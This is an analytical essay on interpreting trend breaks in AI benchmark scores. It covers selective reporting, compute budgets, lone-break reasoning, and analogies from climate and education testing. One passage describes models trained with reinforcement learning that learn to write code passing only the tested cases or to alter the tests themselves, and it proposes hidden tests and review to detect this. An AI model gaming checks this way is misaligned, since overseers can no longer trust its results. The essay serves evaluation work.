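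For simple averages the effect of overlap is easy to calculate. If two indices contain m and n benchmarks and share s of them, and each benchmark has independent errors of the same size, the correlation between the indices' errors is:

correlation = s ÷ √(m × n)

Two indices of ten benchmarks that share six have a correlation of 0.6 from the overlap alone, and an index of eight benchmarks contained in an index of forty has a correlation of 0.45 with it. The ECI weights its benchmarks in a more complicated way, but shared benchmarks still raise the correlation. Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, shares benchmarks with the ECI, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a system card with a section on OpenAI's own version. Analysts should recompute any two of these indices without their common benchmarks before counting them as independent measures.

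Two indices can also share a source of scores. If both take their figures from a company's launch announcement, both depend on what the company chose to publish. In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new model on 30 benchmarks, each with a 10% chance of a false break, and publishes only the three that look best. The chance that at least three of the 30 break falsely is 59%. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, three agreeing measures multiplied the odds of a real change by 512. If the company picked the three from 30, they multiply the odds by about 1.7.

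Companies can select settings and runs as well as benchmarks. Fortune (2026) reported that the draft announcement of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sent to journalists gave a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live version gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's results on the adapted setup were 98.6% at the maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower one, so OpenAI may have switched to the better setting. The difference is tiny here, but choosing the best setting would matter on a noisier benchmark. TNW reports that Fortune found changes to five metrics after publication, including scores for rival models, and that OpenAI said the noise in such tests is usually a few percentage points.

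Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for companies rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered Fortune a more innocent explanation: model versions, software and grading are all still changing in the hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score. Some of OpenAI's revisions raised its competitors' scores, which fits Chen's explanation better. Under either explanation, a table compiled by the developer counts as one source, however many benchmarks it contains.

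Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. It reduces the effect by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. Analysts can test for this by refitting the index without developer-reported scores and seeing whether the break remains.

### When the models changed but the ability did not

Most of the causes so far have been in the tests or in what people did with them. A new model can also have a habit that raises its scores on many tests without making it any better at what the tests are meant to measure. Rerunning the old models under the new conditions won't reveal this, because they don't have the habit.

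Guessing is a simple example. A model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test, says that it doesn't know the rest, and scores 60%. The next version knows just as much but guesses on the rest, gets a quarter of those right, and scores 70%. The same ten-point rise will appear on every such test that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Counting the unanswered questions reveals the cause.

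Cheating on automatically graded tasks is more serious. A program that checks code can only run the tests it has, and a model trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded when those tests pass. The model may learn to write code that handles only the tested cases, or to change the tests themselves. Suppose a model honestly solves 50% of the tasks in each of three coding benchmarks, and its successor solves the same tasks but has also learned to trick the checker on a fifth of the others. Scores on all three rise to 60%. The benchmarks would agree even if they had different builders, questions and software.

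A second, hidden set of tests can expose tricks that target the first set. Such tricks will usually fail the hidden tests, while an honest solution should pass both sets about as often. Reviewers can also read the model's working, as METR's do, though they may miss some tricks. Reporting both the raw pass rate and the rate after review is better than reporting a single corrected figure. If the break appears only in the raw rate, the new model has become better at passing tests.

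Whether cheating counts as an ability depends on what the evaluator intends to measure. Finding a hole in a checker takes some skill, and someone who worries about models that evade controls has good reason to measure it, but it is a different ability from writing correct software.

### When more computation counts as capability

A company can also raise its new model's scores on many benchmarks at once by letting it work longer on each answer. There is no well-defined way to correct for this.

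| Invented scores | Small budget | Budget 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 44% | 75% |

The company tested its old model at the small budget and its new one at the large budget, so the published score rose from 40% to 75%. If we first give the old model the larger budget, 15 points come from computation and 20 from the better model. If we change the model first, 31 points come from computation and 4 from the better model. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the new model gains more from extra computation than the old one did, and that additional gain doesn't belong to either cause alone.

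A good working rule is to count a gain as capability to the extent that the old model can't match it with the same budget. The new model's 20-point lead at the large budget counts, because the old model had that budget too. The old model's rise from 40% to 55% doesn't count, because it could already have made that gain with the larger budget. The rule suits reasoning models well, because training makes their long intermediate steps useful.

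The right budget depends on the question. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous task, evaluators should use the largest budget a determined user could afford. To find out whether research methods are improving faster, they should keep the budget fixed. Customers care about price, and a fixed price buys more computation each year as chips improve. A series at constant cost can therefore accelerate because hardware gets cheaper, and that acceleration is real for customers.

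ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and treats efficiency as part of intelligence. This is more informative than a score alone, but the reasoning-effort settings that companies offer are a poor guide to the actual budget. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. More reasoning before each move made the whole run cheaper because the model needed fewer moves. On the adapted setup, the effort setting hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even with it set to none, according to TNW. Using the same effort setting on both setups would therefore control for almost nothing that matters.

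### Independence against sameness

As measures become more independent, they become less likely to measure the same ability, and eventually they measure different things. A second mathematics test from the same builders, with the same format and grader, almost certainly measures the same ability as the first, but it shares nearly every possible fault. A record of how often mathematicians use a model's proofs shares very few of those faults, but it also depends on prices, habits and how pleasant the model is to work with, so it may not measure mathematical ability at all.

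Some illustrative numbers show that the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. A benchmark score has jumped, either because ability changed or because of some fault, and an analyst can check a second measure that is either closely or distantly related to the benchmark.

| Second measure | Chance that it breaks if ability changed | Chance that it breaks if a fault moved the benchmark | Effect on the odds of a real change if it breaks | Effect if it stays on trend |
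|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative | 0.9 | 0.7 | × 1.3 | × 0.33 |
| Distant relative | 0.4 | 0.05 | × 8 | × 0.63 |

A break on the distant measure is strong evidence of a real change, because the fault was unlikely to affect that measure. If it stays flat, we learn little, because it might have done so even if the change were real. A jump on the close relative adds almost nothing, because it would probably have happened either way, but if the close relative stays on trend, the odds of a real change fall to a third. Distant measures are therefore more useful for confirming a break, and close ones for checking a suspected fault.

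Another approach is to change one feature of the test at a time. A researcher can start with a multiple-choice mathematics test whose questions are public, write new questions in the same format, then remove the options, then have people grade the answers. Each test is so similar to the next that the two clearly measure the same ability, while the first and last have little in common except the mathematics. If the jump in scores appears on every test, the features that changed can't have caused it alone. If it disappears at one step, the feature changed there is the first one to suspect. This is slow, and it doesn't remove faults that all the tests share, such as a generous token budget.

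Analysts can also work out how two different measures were related before the break. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a ten-point gain should roughly quadruple it. If the horizon only doubles after such a gain, something has changed that affects one measure and not the other. But the relation came from earlier models and may not hold for new ones, and the horizon's margins of error are wide enough to hide all but large departures from it.

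Sometimes the analyst does best to weaken the claim. If coding tests, medical exams and records of office work all jump together, they may not all measure one narrow construct such as reasoning, but they still support the broader claim that models have become more capable across many kinds of work. That claim is less precise about what changed, but the analyst can be more confident in it.

### Practical checks

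No single check deals with every shared fault, so it helps to know what each one leaves open.

| Check | Faults that it can expose | Faults that it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Items that people wrote after the model's training ended | Leaked questions | Training on the same kind of task |
| Items that stay private | Leaks to the public web | Items that the company saw in earlier tests |
| Outside testers who publish every result | Selective reporting, the developer's own setup | A grader or setup that everyone uses |
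| Another format and another grader | Format skills, a biased judge | A larger token budget |
| Old models under the new conditions | Changes of setup, grader or budget | New habits such as guessing or cheating |
| Predictions that analysts fixed in advance | Choosing measures after seeing the scores | Faults in the measures themselves |

A benchmark that appears after the break has no earlier trend. Its builders have to run older models on it while the companies still offer them, though models with downloadable parameters are more likely to remain available. New tests can also be biased against the best model, because builders who want a hard benchmark often discard questions that current models answer correctly. This artificially lowers the score of the model used for filtering, so its next rival or successor will seem to make a jump. Builders can avoid this by filtering with several models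 or by setting the difficulty from human results.

Outside testers add the most when they choose the benchmarks themselves. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as its predecessor. The firm measured gains on some components and losses on others, which readers could not have learned from the launch table alone. It then rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test sets.

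A prediction is a useful check only if it can fail. Suppose a model's score on a mathematics benchmark has just jumped, and an analyst believes the model really improved. A new set of private contest problems will appear next month. Using older models' results, the analyst predicts that the new model will score about 45% on them if ability stayed on its old trend and about 65% if the jump was real. Before anyone runs the test, the analyst publishes both figures, the setup and the token budget, names a medical knowledge test as a control, and states that a score under 55% will count against the improvement. A score of 64% would then be some evidence that the improvement was real, because the analyst made every choice before seeing it.

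## What a break on a single benchmark shows

The lone-break claim blames the benchmark when no other measure breaks with it. Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. One benchmark shows a break. Several other measures of the same ability, taken on the same models, do not.
2. If the ability had changed, the other measures would probably have shown it.
3. So the ability probably did not change.
4. Without a change in the ability, only something peculiar to the one benchmark could have caused the break.
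5. So the benchmark is misleading.

When only one benchmark shows a break, the conclusion that the ability did not change depends on how sensitive the other measures are to such a change. Attributing the break to a flaw in the benchmark requires more evidence, because chance can also produce a break on a single benchmark, as can a company preparing its model for that test.

### Five benchmarks and one break

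Suppose, as in the calculation for three agreeing measures, that each benchmark shows a real change with a chance of 0.8, breaks falsely with a chance of 0.1, and errs independently of the others. There are five benchmarks, and only one of them has broken. The chance of this pattern is:

- if the ability changed: 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0013
- if it did not: 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.0656

The pattern is about 51 times as likely if the models have not improved as if they have, so someone who began 90% sure that they had improved would drop to 15%.

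Now suppose the other four benchmarks are nearly saturated, and each would show a real change only 20% of the time. If the ability changed, the chance of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.8⁴ = 0.328, so the same five results favor a real change by about 5 to 1.

| Chance that each of the other four shows a real change | Chance of the pattern if the ability changed | What the pattern favors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0013 | No change, 51 to 1 |
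| 0.6 | 0.020 | No change, 3 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.104 | A real change, 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.328 | A real change, 5 to 1 |

The conclusion reverses when the chance of detection is about 46%, and analysts can estimate that chance before interpreting the break. For example, suppose older models scored 50% on one 500-question benchmark and 97% on another. If the curves relating score to capability are equally steep, an improvement that raises the first score to 69% raises the second only to 98.6%. The random error in the difference between old and new scores is about 3 points on the first benchmark and 0.9 on the second, so the improvement is about six times the error on the first but less than twice the error on the second.

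The ratio of 51 to 1 also assumes that the four flat benchmarks would miss a real change independently of one another. But they may share a blind spot. For example, all four might give models too few tokens for a new kind of reasoning, or use only short questions when the models have improved at long tasks. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a blind spot, and that with it, a real change would move each of the four no more often than a false break would. The ratio then falls from 51 to about 1.2. Adding more flat benchmarks with the same blind spot barely helps, because the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ (8 × 0.1), or 1.25. A fault shared by several benchmarks limits the argument from agreement in the same way.

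Chance alone will also produce many lone breaks. If nothing has changed and each benchmark has a 0.1 chance of a false break, the chance of at least one false break is 41% among five benchmarks and 99% among 41, the number in the ECI. An analyst who goes through a long list, picks the benchmark with the most striking jump and looks for a flaw in it may be trying to explain noise.

### How climate scientists find a faulty weather station

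Climate scientists have used the lone-break argument for decades and have tested how often it works. A weather station's temperature record can jump because the climate changed, or because someone moved the station or replaced its thermometer. Alexandersson (1986), in *A homogeneity test applied to precipitation data*, checked rainfall records from south-western Sweden by dividing each station's values by a reference value, a kind of mean of the surrounding stations. A wet decade raises both values and doesn't change the ratio, but a new rain gauge at one station does. The significant breaks he found ranged in size from 5% to 25%. He recommended using the test together with the station's written history.

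A reference built from neighboring stations includes those stations' own faults, so Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, compared stations two at a time. Suppose that station A moved in 1982 and stations B to E did not. The differences between A and each of the others all jump in that year, and the differences among the other four do not. Each jump counts against both stations in the pair, so A collects four counts and the others one each. The algorithm attributes the break to the station with the most counts, removes the counts that it caused, and repeats until no station has more than one count for any date. At Chula Vista, California, it found two breaks, which matched recorded station moves in January 1982 and April 1985.

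Menne and Williams then tested the algorithm on simulated records with artificial jumps at random dates. It found 67% of the jumps, and about 7% of the breaks it reported were false. Most of the jumps it missed were small. In another simulation, the station under test had no jumps, but each of its five neighbors had two. The pairwise algorithm left the station alone 95% of the time. The older method, which compares a station with an average of its neighbors, always reported a false break there. In the same way, a fault in a composite index can look like a fault in the benchmark being compared with it.

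Menne and Williams choose a station's neighbors by how closely their month-to-month changes agree, so that old jumps don't distort the choice. This would carry over well to AI, where researchers could choose comparison benchmarks by whether scores rise together from one model to the next. The pairwise method matched the older one at finding breaks only when a station had at least seven neighbors, and AI researchers rarely have seven benchmarks of one ability with scores for the same models.

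The counting rule works only if the faulty stations are a minority. Suppose A stays as it was, and B, C, D and E all get new thermometers on the same day, each reading half a degree low. The four differences that involve A jump and the other six do not, just as when A moved, so the algorithm wrongly attributes the fault to A. If all five stations get the new thermometers, no difference jumps, and the fault looks like a change in the climate. Menne and Williams acknowledge that comparison is ineffective if every station makes the same change on the same date. The American network came fairly close to this in the mid- and late 1980s, when about two-thirds of its sites replaced liquid-in-glass thermometers with electronic ones. The replacement took several years, so a newly equipped station still had neighbors that hadn't changed.

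Benchmarks could produce the same reversal. If four of five benchmarks switch to software that keeps a model's private reasoning between steps, their scores will jump, and the fifth will look like the odd one out although only it stayed the same. A benchmark that is the only one without a break, as WeirdML was in 2024, is therefore as ambiguous as one that is the only one with a break. Station histories are the best protection, because a statistical test at a known date can detect smaller shifts than a search over all dates. The equivalent for a benchmark is a public log of every change to its questions, grader and software.

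### Why comparison reveals only relative drift

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder in a safe near Paris. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) occasionally compared it with its official copies, which were kept there too. Over about a century, the copies became roughly 50 micrograms heavier than the original, on average. According to EurekAlert!'s *the International Prototype of the Kilogram*, nobody really knows why.

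The original weighed exactly one kilogram by definition, so the official description had to be that the copies were growing heavier. But the original may just as well have lost material, or all the cylinders may have gained some and the copies more. Weighing them against one another can't distinguish these cases, because a balance shows only differences. Having several copies and only one original doesn't settle the matter either, because the copies were made of the same alloy and cleaned in the same way, so they could have changed together.

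A later check showed that a whole group of standards can drift together. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram*, a 2015 report on weighings at the BIPM, describes a comparison of the original with its six official copies, after a washing that removed about 15 micrograms from each. Relative to the original, the copies had moved by only 1 microgram on average since the previous check of 1988–1992, so the earlier divergence had not continued. But all the working standards, the cylinders the BIPM used for everyday calibrations, had lost mass, and the unit it passed on to others was off by 35 micrograms. Comparing the working standards only with one another would have hidden any loss they had in common.

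The solution was to define the kilogram by a physical constant instead of an object. Laboratories now derive it independently, but their results don't agree perfectly. According to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025), they therefore use a consensus value, which moved by 5 micrograms in March 2026. Unlike a physical object, an AI model with downloadable parameters doesn't wear, so retesting it can reveal a change in the testing conditions.

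Test questions have the same problem as the cylinders. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, use the simplest item response model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change that chance, so the answers show only how difficult the questions are relative to one another. In one example, two groups answer three questions, and an analyst who wants to know which questions are unusually easy or hard for one group first has to pick one question as the zero point.

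| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 as zero: difficulty for group A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Question 1 as zero: difficulty for group B | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Question 2 as zero: difficulty for group A | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Question 2 as zero: difficulty for group B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the first zero point, questions 2 and 3 are both 1.5 units easier for group B than for group A. With the second, question 1 is 1.5 units harder for group B and the other questions are equally hard for both groups. The two descriptions fit the answers equally well. Many analysts would blame question 1, on the principle that questions that behave differently between groups are always a minority. Bechger and Maris call this principle an opinion that no evidence can prove or disprove. They also cite a colleague's observation that the same questions could be a minority in one test and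 a majority in another.

This happens with real data too. Bechger and Maris ran three standard methods on the answers of 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers to six questions, looking for questions whose difficulty depended on the teachers' earlier education. All three methods flagged the same four questions. After they removed two of these, the other two were no longer flagged, but a question that had passed the first time was.

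In AI testing, the two groups would be the models released before and after some date, and the questions would be benchmarks. Suppose one benchmark rises 1.5 units above its trend and two others stay on theirs. Either the first became easier for new models, or ability rose by an extra 1.5 units and the other two became harder for them. The second is possible because software that discards a model's reasoning makes benchmarks harder for models that rely on it, and one such handicap could hold scores down on both benchmarks. To choose between these explanations, analysts need evidence from outside the scores, such as logs of models running out of tokens on the two benchmarks that stayed on trend.

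### Kentucky's school tests

In the early 1990s Kentucky reformed its schools and introduced a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), to hold them accountable. Education Week (1994) reported that the average index rose from 26.4 to 33.2 points for grade 4 in a single year, and from 27.9 to 38.4 for grade 12. Koretz and Barron (1998), in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, investigated whether gains like these reflected better learning or inflated scores. They used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as an outside comparison, because it tests a sample of pupils in each state and has little at stake for individual schools. The large gains on KIRIS did not appear on NAEP.

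Kentucky's teachers gave a similar account when Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed them for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. They credited the first gains in their schools far more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge. Their answers are direct evidence of a cause that would raise scores on one test and not the other. A break on a single test is much easier to interpret when its cause is known.

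When a state's gain on its own test doesn't appear on NAEP within two years, that is only weak evidence against a modest real improvement, because NAEP's short-term trends for a single state are noisy. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which compared state tests with NAEP from 2009 to 2024, estimated that these two-year trends have a reliability of only 0.49, meaning that about half of the variation in observed trends is error. A very large gain on the state test should still leave some trace on NAEP. Pooling many states averages out much of the error. On average, the state tests rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP in each two-year period. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, an earlier comparison, also found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

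Even so, such a gap may have causes other than score inflation. reardon and colleagues point out that state tests may cover different content, and that schools may teach to the test, choose which pupils take it, or cheat. NAEP may not be a fixed standard either. Education Next's *Revelations from the TIMSS* reports that American gains on NAEP have been two to three times as large as those on two respected international tests. Either NAEP, which people use to expose inflation in state scores, itself overstates gains, or it covers material that American schools teach and the international tests neglect. As with the cylinders in Paris, adding a third measure shows that at least one has changed relative to the others, but analysts still have to find out which.

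### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had a rating of 1417, which put it in second place (Meta's launch post, quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* gave a more mixed picture of the models, which struggled with long documents.

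The version on the leaderboard was not the one that people could download. After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. It then added the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Rivals that had been out for months ranked higher. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to get better scores, according to Neowin's news page on Llama 4 Maverick.

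Anyone who distrusted the 1417 rating because other tests were less impressive was right. But voters really did prefer the experimental model's answers, so blaming the benchmark would have missed the cause. The mistake was to apply the rating to the public model. Meta had mentioned the experimental version only in connection with LMArena, so the leaderboard and the other benchmarks were probably measuring different models, which would make the first premise of the lone-break argument false.

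LMArena tries to separate content from presentation with a "style control" setting, which adjusts for such things as the length and formatting of answers. The Decoder found that with this setting on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. That is still well above 32nd, although the two places come from different rankings of different versions. A model tuned to please voters can evidently do so in ways that a correction for length and formatting doesn't catch. In response, LMArena changed its policy on what companies may submit.

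### When a lone break is real

A break that appears in only one record can reflect a real change. If a town builds a car park next to a weather station, the thermometer will correctly show that the air around it is warmer. Menne and Williams remove such local trends because they want to measure the region's climate, but they admit that doing so makes the corrected data less useful for studying some causes of temperature change. Similarly, a break may appear on only one benchmark because no other benchmark covers the narrow skill at which models have improved.

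Education researchers raised this point about Texas, where pupils also gained more on the state's test than on NAEP. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argued that nobody should be surprised if scores improve faster on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a generic one. On this view, pupils learned what the state had decided to teach, and NAEP mostly tested other things. The objection is sound, but it means the gain is evidence of progress on the Texas curriculum, not in mathematics or reading generally.

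If no other benchmark covers the skill, the others are no more likely to break when the skill improves than when it doesn't. Their flat scores then don't affect the calculation, and the lone break keeps its full weight of 8 to 1. GPT-6 Astra may be an example, since it leapt ahead on ARC-AGI-3 but not on Artificial Analysis's general index. Few components of that index resemble ARC-AGI-3's games, so its flat score is weak evidence about whether the skill those games require improved.

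Anyone can defend a break on a single benchmark as a real improvement by describing the skill so narrowly that only that benchmark tests it, and then no other result could count against the claim. To make the claim testable, its supporters should describe the skill without mentioning the benchmark and ask a different group to write new tasks for it. If the improvement is real, the same models should do unusually well on the new tasks. If they don't, the gain came from something specific to the original benchmark, such as familiarity with its format.

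A benchmark may also show a broad improvement before others do because its difficulty matches the models' current level. In the invented example below, three benchmarks measure the same ability, with difficulties of 120, 150 and 180 and a discrimination of 0.15 each. Ability rises slowly to 150, then by ten points with each model.

| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark | Middle benchmark | Hard benchmark |
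|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 160 | 100% | 82% | 5% |
| 3 | 170 | 100% | 95% | 18% |
| 4 | 180 | 100% | 99% | 50% |

At the second model, only the middle benchmark jumps noticeably. The hard benchmark makes its largest jump at the fourth model, when the middle one is already saturated. An analyst who accepts a break only if several benchmarks jump at the same model would dismiss both jumps, although the same steady rise in ability caused them.

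Later results can help distinguish a broad improvement from a flaw in the benchmark. If the middle benchmark was the first to show a broad improvement, scores on harder benchmarks of the same ability should start to rise as the next models arrive. A leak of its questions gives no reason to expect that rise. The analyst should say in advance which harder benchmark ought to move and by when, because models will eventually improve anyway and a late rise proves little.

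Kentucky's reading scores illustrate how little a break on a single benchmark shows. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that the state's fourth graders read better on the national test in 1998 than in 1994. The gain had been in doubt because Kentucky had excluded some pupils with disabilities from that test. A researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. This doesn't establish that the state test had picked up the same improvement years earlier, because four more years of teaching could have produced the national gain. Teachers had also attributed the earlier jump in state scores mainly to test preparation.

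## The 2024 acceleration on four measures

The best-documented acceleration of AI scores came in 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared four measures and found a 2024 trend break in three of them, but none in the fourth, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Epoch AI links the break to reasoning models, which first came out in September 2024. In August 2026, Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research group Forethought, suggested instead that the tests changed at about the same time as the models and that this bent the trends in the same way.

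### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI first reported the acceleration from data through December 2025. It fitted two joined lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterward, which Epoch AI reports as a 90% acceleration. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

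To measure the earlier pace, Epoch AI needed a longer history than the ECI normally covers, so it included models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores. Four of the six records before the acceleration come from that period. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that such early scores are very uncertain, though the full analysis reports that leaving them out doesn't substantially change the conclusions.

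The evidence for a bend was moderate. The BIC was lower for two lines (47.0) than for one (50.4), a difference Epoch AI converts into a factor of 5.7 in favor of two. When it resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% interval for the new pace ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. This kind of procedure raised false alarms in 38% of Ho and colleagues' simulations.

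The dates don't match well either. The 90% interval for the ECI's bend ends in August 2024, so it excludes both the October date for the time horizon and 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The fitting method may be partly responsible. It uses joined lines, which can't show a jump, so if scores do jump, the fit tends to put the bend too early. For example, if the record rises by 6 points a year, jumps by 5 points in September 2024, and then rises by 14 points a year, the later line extended backwards meets the earlier one 5 ÷ (14 − 6) years before the jump. That is seven and a half months earlier, around the start of February 2024.

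### Eight curves tested on later scores

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a harder test. Besides the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, it covered an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another that it built from WeirdML's results. For both of the new indices it used an item response model. Eight curves competed to describe each measure, where t is time in years and the other letters are fitted numbers:

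| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Joined lines | One line, or two that meet, whichever has the lower BIC | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
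| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Scores become infinite at a fixed date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early scores only, used it to predict the next six months of scores, and measured the error. It then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process. The first cutoff was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2025 for WeirdML. This test doesn't reward a flexible curve for fitting noise, because noise doesn't help predict later scores.

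Hindsight still had some influence. The fits didn't use later scores, but Epoch AI chose the curves in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models mattered. Nobody in early 2024 would have thought to separate reasoning models from the rest.

Many releases close together can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of three companies, and two versions with a value for every day. The main conclusions were the same in all four. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping a single observation or a block of days would change which curve ranked first, though it describes this check as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

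The reasoning split predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on each measure several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. This matters to forecasters because a split into two lines implies that the new pace will stay constant, while an exponential implies that it will keep rising.

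It is fairer to count these three measures as two, because most of the mathematics index comes from benchmarks that also count towards the ECI, while METR's horizon is based on METR's own tasks. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be less general than its headline numbers suggest, and it would like to add benchmarks from other fields that cover enough years of models.

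### Why WeirdML stayed on its line

A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, a benchmark that asks models to write code that learns from an unfamiliar data set, for example to recognize which of five shapes a cloud of points contains. Epoch AI attributes the missing break to unusually tight conditions. A model gets five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The other caveat, that progress may have sped up more on tasks with checkable answers, doesn't explain this result, because a program scores WeirdML too.

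WeirdML was sensitive enough to show a general acceleration as large as the ECI's. The ECI record stood at about 127 in April 2024 and 154 in November 2025. At the old pace it would have reached only about 140. With WeirdML's difficulty of 145.4 and discrimination of 0.08, the expected scores are:

- at an ability of 140: σ(0.08 × (140 − 145.4)), or 39%
- at an ability of 154: σ(0.08 × (154 − 145.4)), or 67%

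A 28-point gap should show up even on a noisy benchmark. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. That is too little to establish the earlier pace of progress, so an analyst can't tell whether progress sped up.

A second analysis, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, has the same gap. The benchmark's creator asked four AI models to estimate how long a typical human researcher would need for each task, then used the estimates to convert the scores of ten record-setting models into time horizons. These rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). Nobody has timed people on the tasks, and for three of them the AI models' estimates were three to eight times as long as the creator's own. The plot shows no change in slope in spring 2024, but the creator gives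 this little weight because only a couple of the models are older than that.

That doubling time is close to METR's recent one of about four months and shorter than its earlier one of seven months, so progress on WeirdML has not lagged since 2024. Either models were already improving this fast on WeirdML in 2023, or there are too few early scores to show a slower start.

### One artefact for several measures

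Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), argues that the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon may come from a shared fault. He begins with the ECI's assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, so that going from 50% to 73% always takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. The data can't settle whether this is right. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues got about as good a fit when they replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at both ends.

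Many of the index's benchmarks came out from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are likely to do best. Lewis suspects that this tilted the index's single scale towards reasoning. If so, models that are good at reasoning would rise faster on the scale than earlier models had, even if general capability kept improving at its old pace.

If so, the fitted discriminations should also have risen, and they did. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have an average discrimination about 1.5 times that of older ones. The ratio is about 2 when Lewis removes the penalty Epoch AI uses to hold the estimates down. In the mathematics index, the one benchmark from before 2024 has a discrimination 30% to 40% lower than the others. Lewis thinks this index has a smaller kink than the ECI, which would fit a smaller tilt, but he concedes that he may be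 seeing what he wants to see.

The tilt could mean two different things. In the invented example below, old tests measure only general ability, and new tests weight general ability and reasoning equally. The index uses the old tests before 2024 and the new ones afterwards.

| Points gained per year | Reasoning sped up: before 2024 | Reasoning sped up: after | Reasoning was always fast: before 2024 | Reasoning was always fast: after |
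|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reasoning ability | 8 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Index | 8 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| New tests, given to all models | 8 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The index accelerates by the same amount whether the models really changed, although only in reasoning, or progress kept the same pace and only the mix of tests changed. Running the new tests on the old models distinguishes the two cases. The real ECI is messier than this because one fit covers all models at once and some older models have been run on newer tests.

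Lewis describes a different mechanism with a similar result for the time horizon. METR built its suite by combining existing sets of tasks. About a quarter of the tasks, the shortest ones, come from Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), and most of the rest come from Human-Calibrated Autonomous Software Tasks (HCAST). Lewis found that the share of tasks solved by the best models grew faster after it passed about 25%, which is where the short tasks run out.

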